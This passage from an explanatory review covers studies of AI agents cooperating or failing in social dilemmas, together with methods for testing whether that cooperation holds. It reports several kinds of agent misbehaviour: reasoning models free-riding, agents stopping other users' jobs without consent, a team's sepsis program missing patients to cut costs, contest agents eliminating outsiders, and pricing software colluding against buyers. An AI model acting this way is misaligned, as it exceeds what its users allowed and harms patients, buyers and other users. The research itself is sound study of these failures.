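In Vallinder and Hughes's experiments, groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents cooperated most successfully, followed by Gemini 1.5 Flash and then GPT-4o. Over the generations, the Claude agents developed more elaborate ways to penalise free-riders, including checks on how a partner's earlier partners had behaved, while GPT-4o's strategies became more distrustful. When agents could pay to punish others, only the Claude groups earned more. Results also varied between runs of the same model, apparently because the first generation's strategies differed by chance.

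### Free-riding by reasoning models

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, found that several models that reason at length before answering free-rode instead of cooperating. Seven agents played 15 rounds, each receiving 20 tokens a round to keep or contribute. Contributions were multiplied by 1.6 and shared equally, so in a group of seven an agent got back only 0.23 tokens for each token it contributed. Before contributing, agents chose between a group with sanctions and one without. Members of the group with sanctions received 20 more tokens, which they could keep or spend on rewarding or fining other members. Each token spent either gave another member 1 token or took away 3.

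| Players | Average contribution | Free-riders (5 tokens or fewer) | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 7% | 0.22 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 30% | 0.88 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 0.60 |
| People in an earlier experiment | 18.3 | not reported | 1.66 |

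The first two models are ordinary, and the four rows below them are reasoning models from OpenAI. More reasoning did not always reduce contributions. At the high reasoning setting, o3-mini contributed more on average than at the low setting, but its agents split into generous contributors and free-riders. They also earned only 37 tokens a round, less than the 40 they would have had if nobody had contributed or sanctioned. Each punishment destroys 4 tokens, 1 from the punisher and 3 from its target, whereas a reward only moves a token from one agent to another. The ordinary models sustained contributions mostly with rewards, unlike the people, who punished more often than they rewarded.

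More recently, *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found little contrast between reasoning and ordinary models. It tested six models in four single-round dilemmas, and all the recent ones defected almost every time, with or without reasoning. The older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games. *CoopEval* instructed every model to maximise its own points, whereas Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues left the goal open, so the newer result is weak evidence of how the models behave without such an instruction.

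Tewolde and colleagues then added arrangements that can make cooperation pay. The scores below run from 0% if everyone defects to 100% if everyone cooperates:

| Arrangement | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| New partners, with a record of their past actions and of their earlier partners' actions | 23% |
| New partners, with a record of their past actions only | 32% |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% |
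| A mediator | 70% |
| Binding contracts | 80% |

A mediator is a program that follows a published rule to act for any agent that delegates to it. In the running example, the rule could be to cooperate if both agents delegate and otherwise to defect. If both delegate, they get 2 each. If only one does, the mediator defects for it, and that agent gets the same payoff as if it had defected itself, so delegating is never worse than defecting.

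All these arrangements can in theory support full cooperation, but reputation did much worse than the others. Knowing whom a partner had defected against should allow fairer judgements than image scoring, but the models did worse with this extra information. When the researchers simulated users switching to the best-scoring models, scores rose to at least 99% under the last three arrangements in the table and fell to 2% without any arrangement.

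### Teams that share a goal

A team can also fail when its members have nothing to gain from defecting. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both. Of 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 at $4,000 each. Sending the other 73 home at $500 each would still bring the average to $1,445.

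Teams tended to save money in ways that left patients worse off. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but 5 or less for the two weaker models. On a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, the gap was smallest for Mythos Preview, at 3 points, and ranged from 12 to 17 for the others. A model's behavior on its own, or in one team, is thus a poor guide to its behavior in another team.

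Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member leaves a problem to the others. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, to notice that it missed patients, and to fix the problem when they did notice. Averaged over the models, the single agent's 24-point advantage shrank to 4 points once the analysis accounted for these three behaviours. The evidence was much weaker for the news task, where the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

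Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when their instructions stressed safety, and neither did telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for the whole system. Putting one programmer in charge of safety, with authority to change any file, worked better. The most reliable remedy combined this with a document in which the manager set out the safety requirements. Fines would not have solved the problem, because the agents were doing their assigned parts rather than holding back effort for their own benefit, and none had been assigned the whole system.

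Copies of one model can also hinder each other by making the same choice. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes groups of nine agents that crowded onto one option and left other capacity unused. For OpenAI's Sol model, giving each agent a different number raised the average from 6.00 to 7.25 completed jobs out of eight, while giving all nine the same number lowered it to 5.12. The different numbers hardly changed the crowded option's overall popularity, but they spread the requests more evenly across groups. They did not help Anthropic's Haiku, whose agents all chose the same option with or without them.

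### One agent for each user

When agents work for different people, there may be no manager to assign responsibility. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared teams in which each user had a separate agent with a single coordinator that served everyone. In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. The scores are percentages of the best achievable value:

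| | Coordinator | Team that could exchange messages | Team that could not |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 5** | 64% | 30% | 7% |
| **Claude Sonnet 5** | 32% | 12% | 2% |

Many agents did nothing. As teams grew from 4 to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Runs with such interference usually scored higher, so a good total score can hide behaviour that the affected users would object to. Adding a lead agent that had no jobs of its own and was told to complete the most valuable work improved the Claude teams at every size. With this lead agent, Claude teams with four or eight users beat the coordinator.

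Teams also did worse than the coordinator in three other settings, but for different reasons. In one, agents placed a shared food order or booked a trip, and one user had a special request. Other agents nearly always sent the request to the agent that made the purchase, but that agent received it in time in only 47 to 67% of cases. When a rule blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, 73% of failed Opus 5 runs succeeded, compared with 46% when the researchers simply reran them. In a clinic with a full calendar, Opus 5 agents often gave urgent patients a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. Clearer instructions raised their success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%.

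Much of the loss that Paliskara and colleagues measured therefore came from poor timing, inaction and unclear priorities, which better procedures can fix without changing anyone's payoff. A coordinator avoids many of these problems, but all the users have to trust it with their requests, and the two delivery companies with trade secrets probably would not.

### Learned in the group or recalled from training

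Language models may cooperate because of their experience in the group or because of tendencies they had before joining it. Since the models' parameters stay fixed, researchers can test the group's contribution by removing the channels through which agents influence one another. Cooperation weakened when Piatti and colleagues removed discussion and when Gupta and colleagues removed both voting and information about peers, so the group contributes something. The variation between Vallinder and Hughes's runs also suggests that a group's early history affects how much its agents cooperate.

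The choice of model often matters more than the agents' starting attitudes. In Gupta and colleagues' simulated lake with fast-growing fish stocks, the model accounted for 28% of the variation in survival, and the mix of starting attitudes for only 2%. This alone does not show that the models were recalling anything, because some may just be better at working out what to do. Hiding the payoffs does not rule out recall, since many texts describe the dangers of overfishing. Tewolde and colleagues found that models did best in the prisoner's dilemma, and suspect this may be because the game is simple or appears often in training text.

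Kumar and colleagues tested the influence of training text directly. They trained copies of Qwen3-32B on documents that described the same uses of chatbots but gave the users different motives. In one set most users wanted to help others, and in another most wanted to exploit them. The researchers then put the resulting models in the GovSim fishery:

| Group of five | Runs that lasted 12 months | Average survival |
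|---|---|---|
| Original model only | 5 of 5 | 12 months |
| Four original, one trained on helpful users | 14 of 15 | 11.7 months |
| Four original, one trained on exploitative users | 0 of 15 | 3.7 months |
| All trained on helpful users | 6 of 15 | 9.3 months |
| All trained on exploitative users | 0 of 15 | 1.1 months |

A single agent trained on documents about exploitative chatbot users took an average of 23 tons from the lake in the first month, while its companions took 10 each. In later months, it broke its own promised limit 82% of the time. Training text can therefore affect how a model cooperates with other agents even when the text is about chatbot users and gives the model no strategy to recall. Groups trained entirely on documents about helpful users did worse than the original model, so kinder text did not always produce better groups. Some of that loss may have occurred because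 the extra training made models more likely to break the simulation's required answer format.

It is easiest to tell whether an agent is learning or following a habit when the usual advice to show restraint is wrong. When fish grow back quickly, an agent that fishes too little can starve even though the lake is full, as some of the smaller models did in Gupta and colleagues' experiments after an altruistic start. GPT-4o kept proposing almost the same level of effort. DeepSeek-R1 changed its target early on, then cautiously raised it after round 40, which is better evidence that it was learning from conditions in the lake than restraint alone would have been.

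## Testing whether the cooperation holds

Agents usually train with a few fixed partners or with copies of themselves. If they earn high rewards by the end, they may have learned to reciprocate, or they may only have adapted to those partners. To find out which, a tester freezes an agent's policy and pairs it with other kinds of partner.

### Five partners

The easiest tests to run pair the agent with a copy of itself, a partner that always defects, or a partner that always cooperates. The next tests pair it with strangers, and then with a new learner that trains against the frozen agent to earn as much as it can. The table gives payoffs per round for four simple policies in the running example. All but the last policy start by cooperating, no player makes mistakes, and the new learner has a discount factor of 0.9.

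| Frozen policy | With a copy | With a permanent defector | With an unconditional cooperator | With a new learner, once trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 2 each | −1; defector gets 3 | 2 each | −1; learner gets 3 |
| Tit for tat | 2 each | −1 once, then 0; defector gets 3 once, then 0 | 2 each | 2 each |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 2 each | −0.5 on average; defector averages 1.5 | 2 each | 2 each |
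| Always defect | 0 each | 0 each | 3; cooperator gets −1 | 0 each |

The defector column measures robustness and deterrence. Robustness is how little the agent loses to a partner that never reciprocates, and deterrence is whether that partner would have earned more by cooperating. Tit for tat has both. Win-stay, lose-shift is not robust, because it returns to cooperation every second round and loses 1 each time, for as long as the game lasts. It still deters, since the defector averages 1.5 and could have had 2 by cooperating. Deterrence works only on a partner that responds to its payoffs, such as a learner, rather than one that follows a fixed rule. It also depends on the stakes. With b = 1.8, a permanent defector would average 0.9 against win-stay, lose-shift, more than the 0.8 from mutual cooperation.

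No learner can exploit an agent that always defects, so a tester who checked only whether agents can be exploited would rate it highly. But it fails to cooperate with a copy of itself, and it exploits an agent that always cooperates.

Some weaknesses appear only after a mistake, so the tester should force one. If one of two tit-for-tat agents defects by accident, they take turns defecting from then on, and each averages 1 per round. Two win-stay, lose-shift agents cooperate again two rounds after such a mistake. But if a win-stay, lose-shift agent is paired with an unconditional cooperator, a mistake by either one leads the win-stay, lose-shift agent to defect until the next mistake, earning 3 per round while its partner loses 1.

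Agents that have not met before can fail to sustain cooperation even when both are willing to cooperate. If a tit-for-tat agent meets one that plays win-stay, lose-shift, and one of them defects by accident, they then repeat a three-round cycle in which each defects alone once and both defect once. Each averages 0.67, although both policies would earn 2 with a new learner. Du and colleagues describe the goal as reciprocating with like-minded partners while resisting exploitation by others, and consider it a core challenge to show agents enough different behaviour in training. One method they report is to prepare a policy for each of several types of partner, then infer a stranger's type from its actions.

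Training a new learner against the frozen agent is the hardest test. If the learner earns more than 2 per round, it has learned to exploit the agent, as learners did with GPT-OSS-120B. If it doesn't, the agent may be safe, or the learner may be too weak to find an exploit, so the tester should train several learners by different methods. The learners must also give enough weight to future rewards, which against win-stay, lose-shift means a discount factor above 1/2.

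### Melting Pot

For larger games, *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) provides a standard test of how agents behave with unfamiliar partners, with over 50 games and over 250 test scenarios. A researcher trains a population of "focal" agents, which can practise the game without limit, then places some of them in the same game with "background" agents they have never met. In resident mode the focal agents are the majority, which tests whether their cooperation survives a few unfamiliar visitors. In visitor mode they are the minority and may have to adapt to local conventions. In one scenario of the berry-planting game, for example, four focal agents that prefer red berries join twelve background agents that plant green, and the four do best by going along with green.

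The raw score is the average reward of the focal agents, leaving out the background agents. To compare games, Agapiou and colleagues rescale it:

score = (focal reward − worst agent's reward) / (best agent's reward − worst agent's reward)

The worst agent is usually one that acts at random, and the best is usually an "exploiter", a selfish learner trained for a billion steps on the test scenario itself.

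Neither end of the scale is reliable. In more than ten scenarios, the exploiter did no better than random play. In the Coin Game, random play earns such a large negative reward that everything else looks good by comparison. If random play earned −90 and the best agent earned 10 (invented numbers), a pair of defectors earning 0 would score 0.9. None of the algorithms that Agapiou and colleagues tested learned to cooperate in that game, despite their high scores.

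Agents trained on the group's shared reward did worse on average than selfish ones, but in Cleanup they were the only ones to do significantly better than random. No single reward setting suited every game.

### What contests reward

*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes a public contest that the Melting Pot team ran in 2023. The contest used four games for 7 to 16 players and 51 scenarios the entrants had not seen. Of the 23 teams in the final, eight beat the best earlier algorithm.

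The winner wrote rules by hand for each game instead of training its agents. The rules included a way to tell focal agents from background agents. Teams with high scores often left the background agents badly off. In one recorded episode, two focal agents eliminated the only background agent and then divided the territory between themselves.

The scoring rule rewarded this. Suppose two focal and two background agents each play one round of the running example with each of the others, and the background agents always cooperate. If the focal agents always cooperate too, everyone earns 6. If they cooperate with each other but defect against the background agents, they earn 8 each and win the contest. Each background agent's score then falls from 6 to 0, and the total falls from 24 to 16. Trivedi and colleagues concluded that they should have used several measures of welfare. In hindsight, they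 would also have ranked teams game by game, because the top two did very well in a few games and poorly in the rest.

A later analysis, *Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), supports this. It estimated how well each entry did in scenarios that called for a particular social ability and in scenarios that called for none. The high-scoring entries did especially well when no such ability was needed, and some low-scoring entries were better at reciprocity and at following conventions. The estimates for single abilities are rough because some abilities mattered in only a few scenarios.

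The next contest, in 2024, tested language models in Concordia, a simulator in which agents describe their actions in words and a "game master" program decides what happens. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, describe five kinds of scenario:

- merchants haggle over the price of fruit;
- friends choose a pub;
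- workers decide whether to strike;
- two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders;
- contestants in a reality show play short social dilemmas.

All 25 teams had to use the same small model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, and could change only the code around it, so a larger budget gave no advantage. The average score was 0.426 on a scale from the lowest possible result to the highest. Only five agents clearly beat a simple baseline called the rational agent. Scores were 10 to 20 points lower in scenarios that required persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. A 2024 model of this size is a poor guide to what current models can do. A more lasting lesson is that several participants scored much higher in the practice scenarios than in the final, which suggests they had fitted their agents to the practice set.

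*MINDGAMES* (2026) reports on a newer and larger contest, with 944 agents from 76 teams. One of its four games was a repeated prisoner's dilemma for three players, who talked before each decision and then chose, for each opponent separately, whether to cooperate or defect. At the end, whoever had the highest total received +1 and everyone else −1, with ties counting as wins, whereas in Axelrod's tournaments the points themselves counted. Under the newer rule, three agents that always cooperate all receive +1, and so do three that always defect. An agent that cooperates until the last round and then defects alone wins outright. A high rank in the 2025 game is therefore evidence of strategic skill, but not of cooperation.

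A model's ranking also depends on which other models take part. In a public goods game with contracts, Tewolde and colleagues found that Qwen3-30B came second when all six models were equally common, but second from last once simulated users had switched to more successful models. Results for each pairing are therefore more informative than a single average.

### More agents, other networks, other information

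Agents that cooperate in one population may not do so in a larger or more closely connected one. Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026) tested this in *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation* with 32 deep Q-learners, setting the benefit of cooperation at five times its cost. Each agent played against a randomly chosen neighbour on a network and saw only what that neighbour had done in its previous game.

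In networks where every pair of agents was equally likely to be linked, most runs ended in complete mutual defection once the probability of a link exceeded 20%, or about six neighbours each. Son and colleagues explain that an agent with many neighbours keeps meeting partners with different strategies, so it seldom faces the same response for long. This has much the same effect as lowering the discount factor.

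The arrangement of links also affected mutual defection, as well as the number of neighbours. In a second kind of network, agents had four links on average, and the program redirected some of them at random to create shortcuts. Mutual defection stayed below 60% when the average path between two agents was longer than 3.5 links, but could exceed 90% when it was shorter than 3. Son and colleagues suggest that defection spreads faster along short paths. But redirecting links also breaks up groups of agents that are all neighbours of one another, so path length may not be the only cause.

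More information about a partner can also reduce cooperation. In another experiment, agents could choose partners from the whole population, and some versions told them who each partner was:

| What agents saw of a partner | Mutual cooperation |
|---|---|
| Identity and last action | Below 30% |
| Identity and last five or ten actions | Above 50% |
| Past actions only | No significant difference between one, five and ten |

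When agents know each other's identities, a defector only needs to learn which cooperator to exploit, while a popular cooperator takes much longer because it has to learn to retaliate separately against each defector that picks it. With longer histories, agents relied more on what a partner had done than on who it was.

The agents in these experiments learned from scratch in each network, so the results show what learning leads to under each condition, but not whether agents that already cooperate would continue to do so after moving to another network. A tester could pause learning in agents from a sparse network, place them in a dense one, and measure cooperation before and after they resume learning. It is best to change the number of agents, the links and the information one at a time, since each can have its own effect.

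### Cooperation at other people's expense

The collusion mentioned earlier, in which two sellers keep prices high, is a practical concern because pricing software has long been common. Bertrand and colleagues note that a third of Amazon's largest third-party sellers used it by 2015. In 2020 the economist Emilio Calvano and others showed that Q-learning sellers in a simulated market can learn to keep prices high by rewarding restraint and punishing price cuts.

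Later studies disagree more about why prices rise than about whether they do. Economists have found that even very simple algorithms can raise prices. Some learners also cooperate without any memory of earlier rounds, which resembles the false cooperation that low exploration can produce. A tester can distinguish this from cooperation sustained by retaliation by forcing one seller to cut its price for a single round. If the other seller responds with a cut and both later return to the high price, retaliation is sustaining that price. If the other seller carries on as before, undercutting would have been profitable and the sellers have failed to learn that, though buyers pay too much in either case.

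Evidence also comes from real markets. After 2017, German petrol stations began to adopt pricing programs that use machine learning. According to the study that Bertrand and colleagues cite, profit margins rose only where several competitors had adopted such programs. This fits the idea that the programs learn to avoid competing with one another, although we cannot tell from margins alone how they do so.

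Sellers like these would do well in most of the tests above. Suppose keeping prices high earns them 2 each, as in the running example, and costs buyers 5 (4 in higher payments and 1 from purchases they no longer make). A test that counts only the sellers shows a gain of 4, the most they can achieve, but including the buyers turns this into a net loss of 1.

A test therefore needs a list of everyone the agents affect, including people who don't play the game. Buyers have no moves in the sellers' dilemma, so the tester has to add them to the model. The tester should report the buyers' results separately from the sellers', because a single total would hide a loss of 5 for the buyers behind a gain of 6 for the sellers. For games with background agents, Agapiou and colleagues propose reporting those agents' average reward and how equal their rewards are. These figures are most informative when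 compared with a baseline, such as what the same background agents earn when other agents replace the focal agents.

### From symptom to check

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates with copies but not with strangers | A convention peculiar to its training partners | Pair it with agents from separate training runs |
| Keeps losing to a permanent defector | It cooperates unconditionally, or keeps trying again | See whether the defector earns more than it would by cooperating |
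| A new learner earns more than mutual cooperation pays | Weak or predictable retaliation, or belief in false claims | Train several new learners and study what they do |
| One mistake ends cooperation | An unforgiving rule, or two rules that clash | Force a mistake and count the rounds until both cooperate again |
| Neither agent reacts when the other defects | False cooperation | Freeze one agent as an unconditional cooperator and see whether the other learns to exploit it |
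| Cooperation falls in larger or denser groups | An agent's actions have less effect on how others later treat it | Vary group size, links and information separately |
| The agents gain while others lose | Favouritism within the group, or collusion | Report outsiders' results separately, against a baseline |
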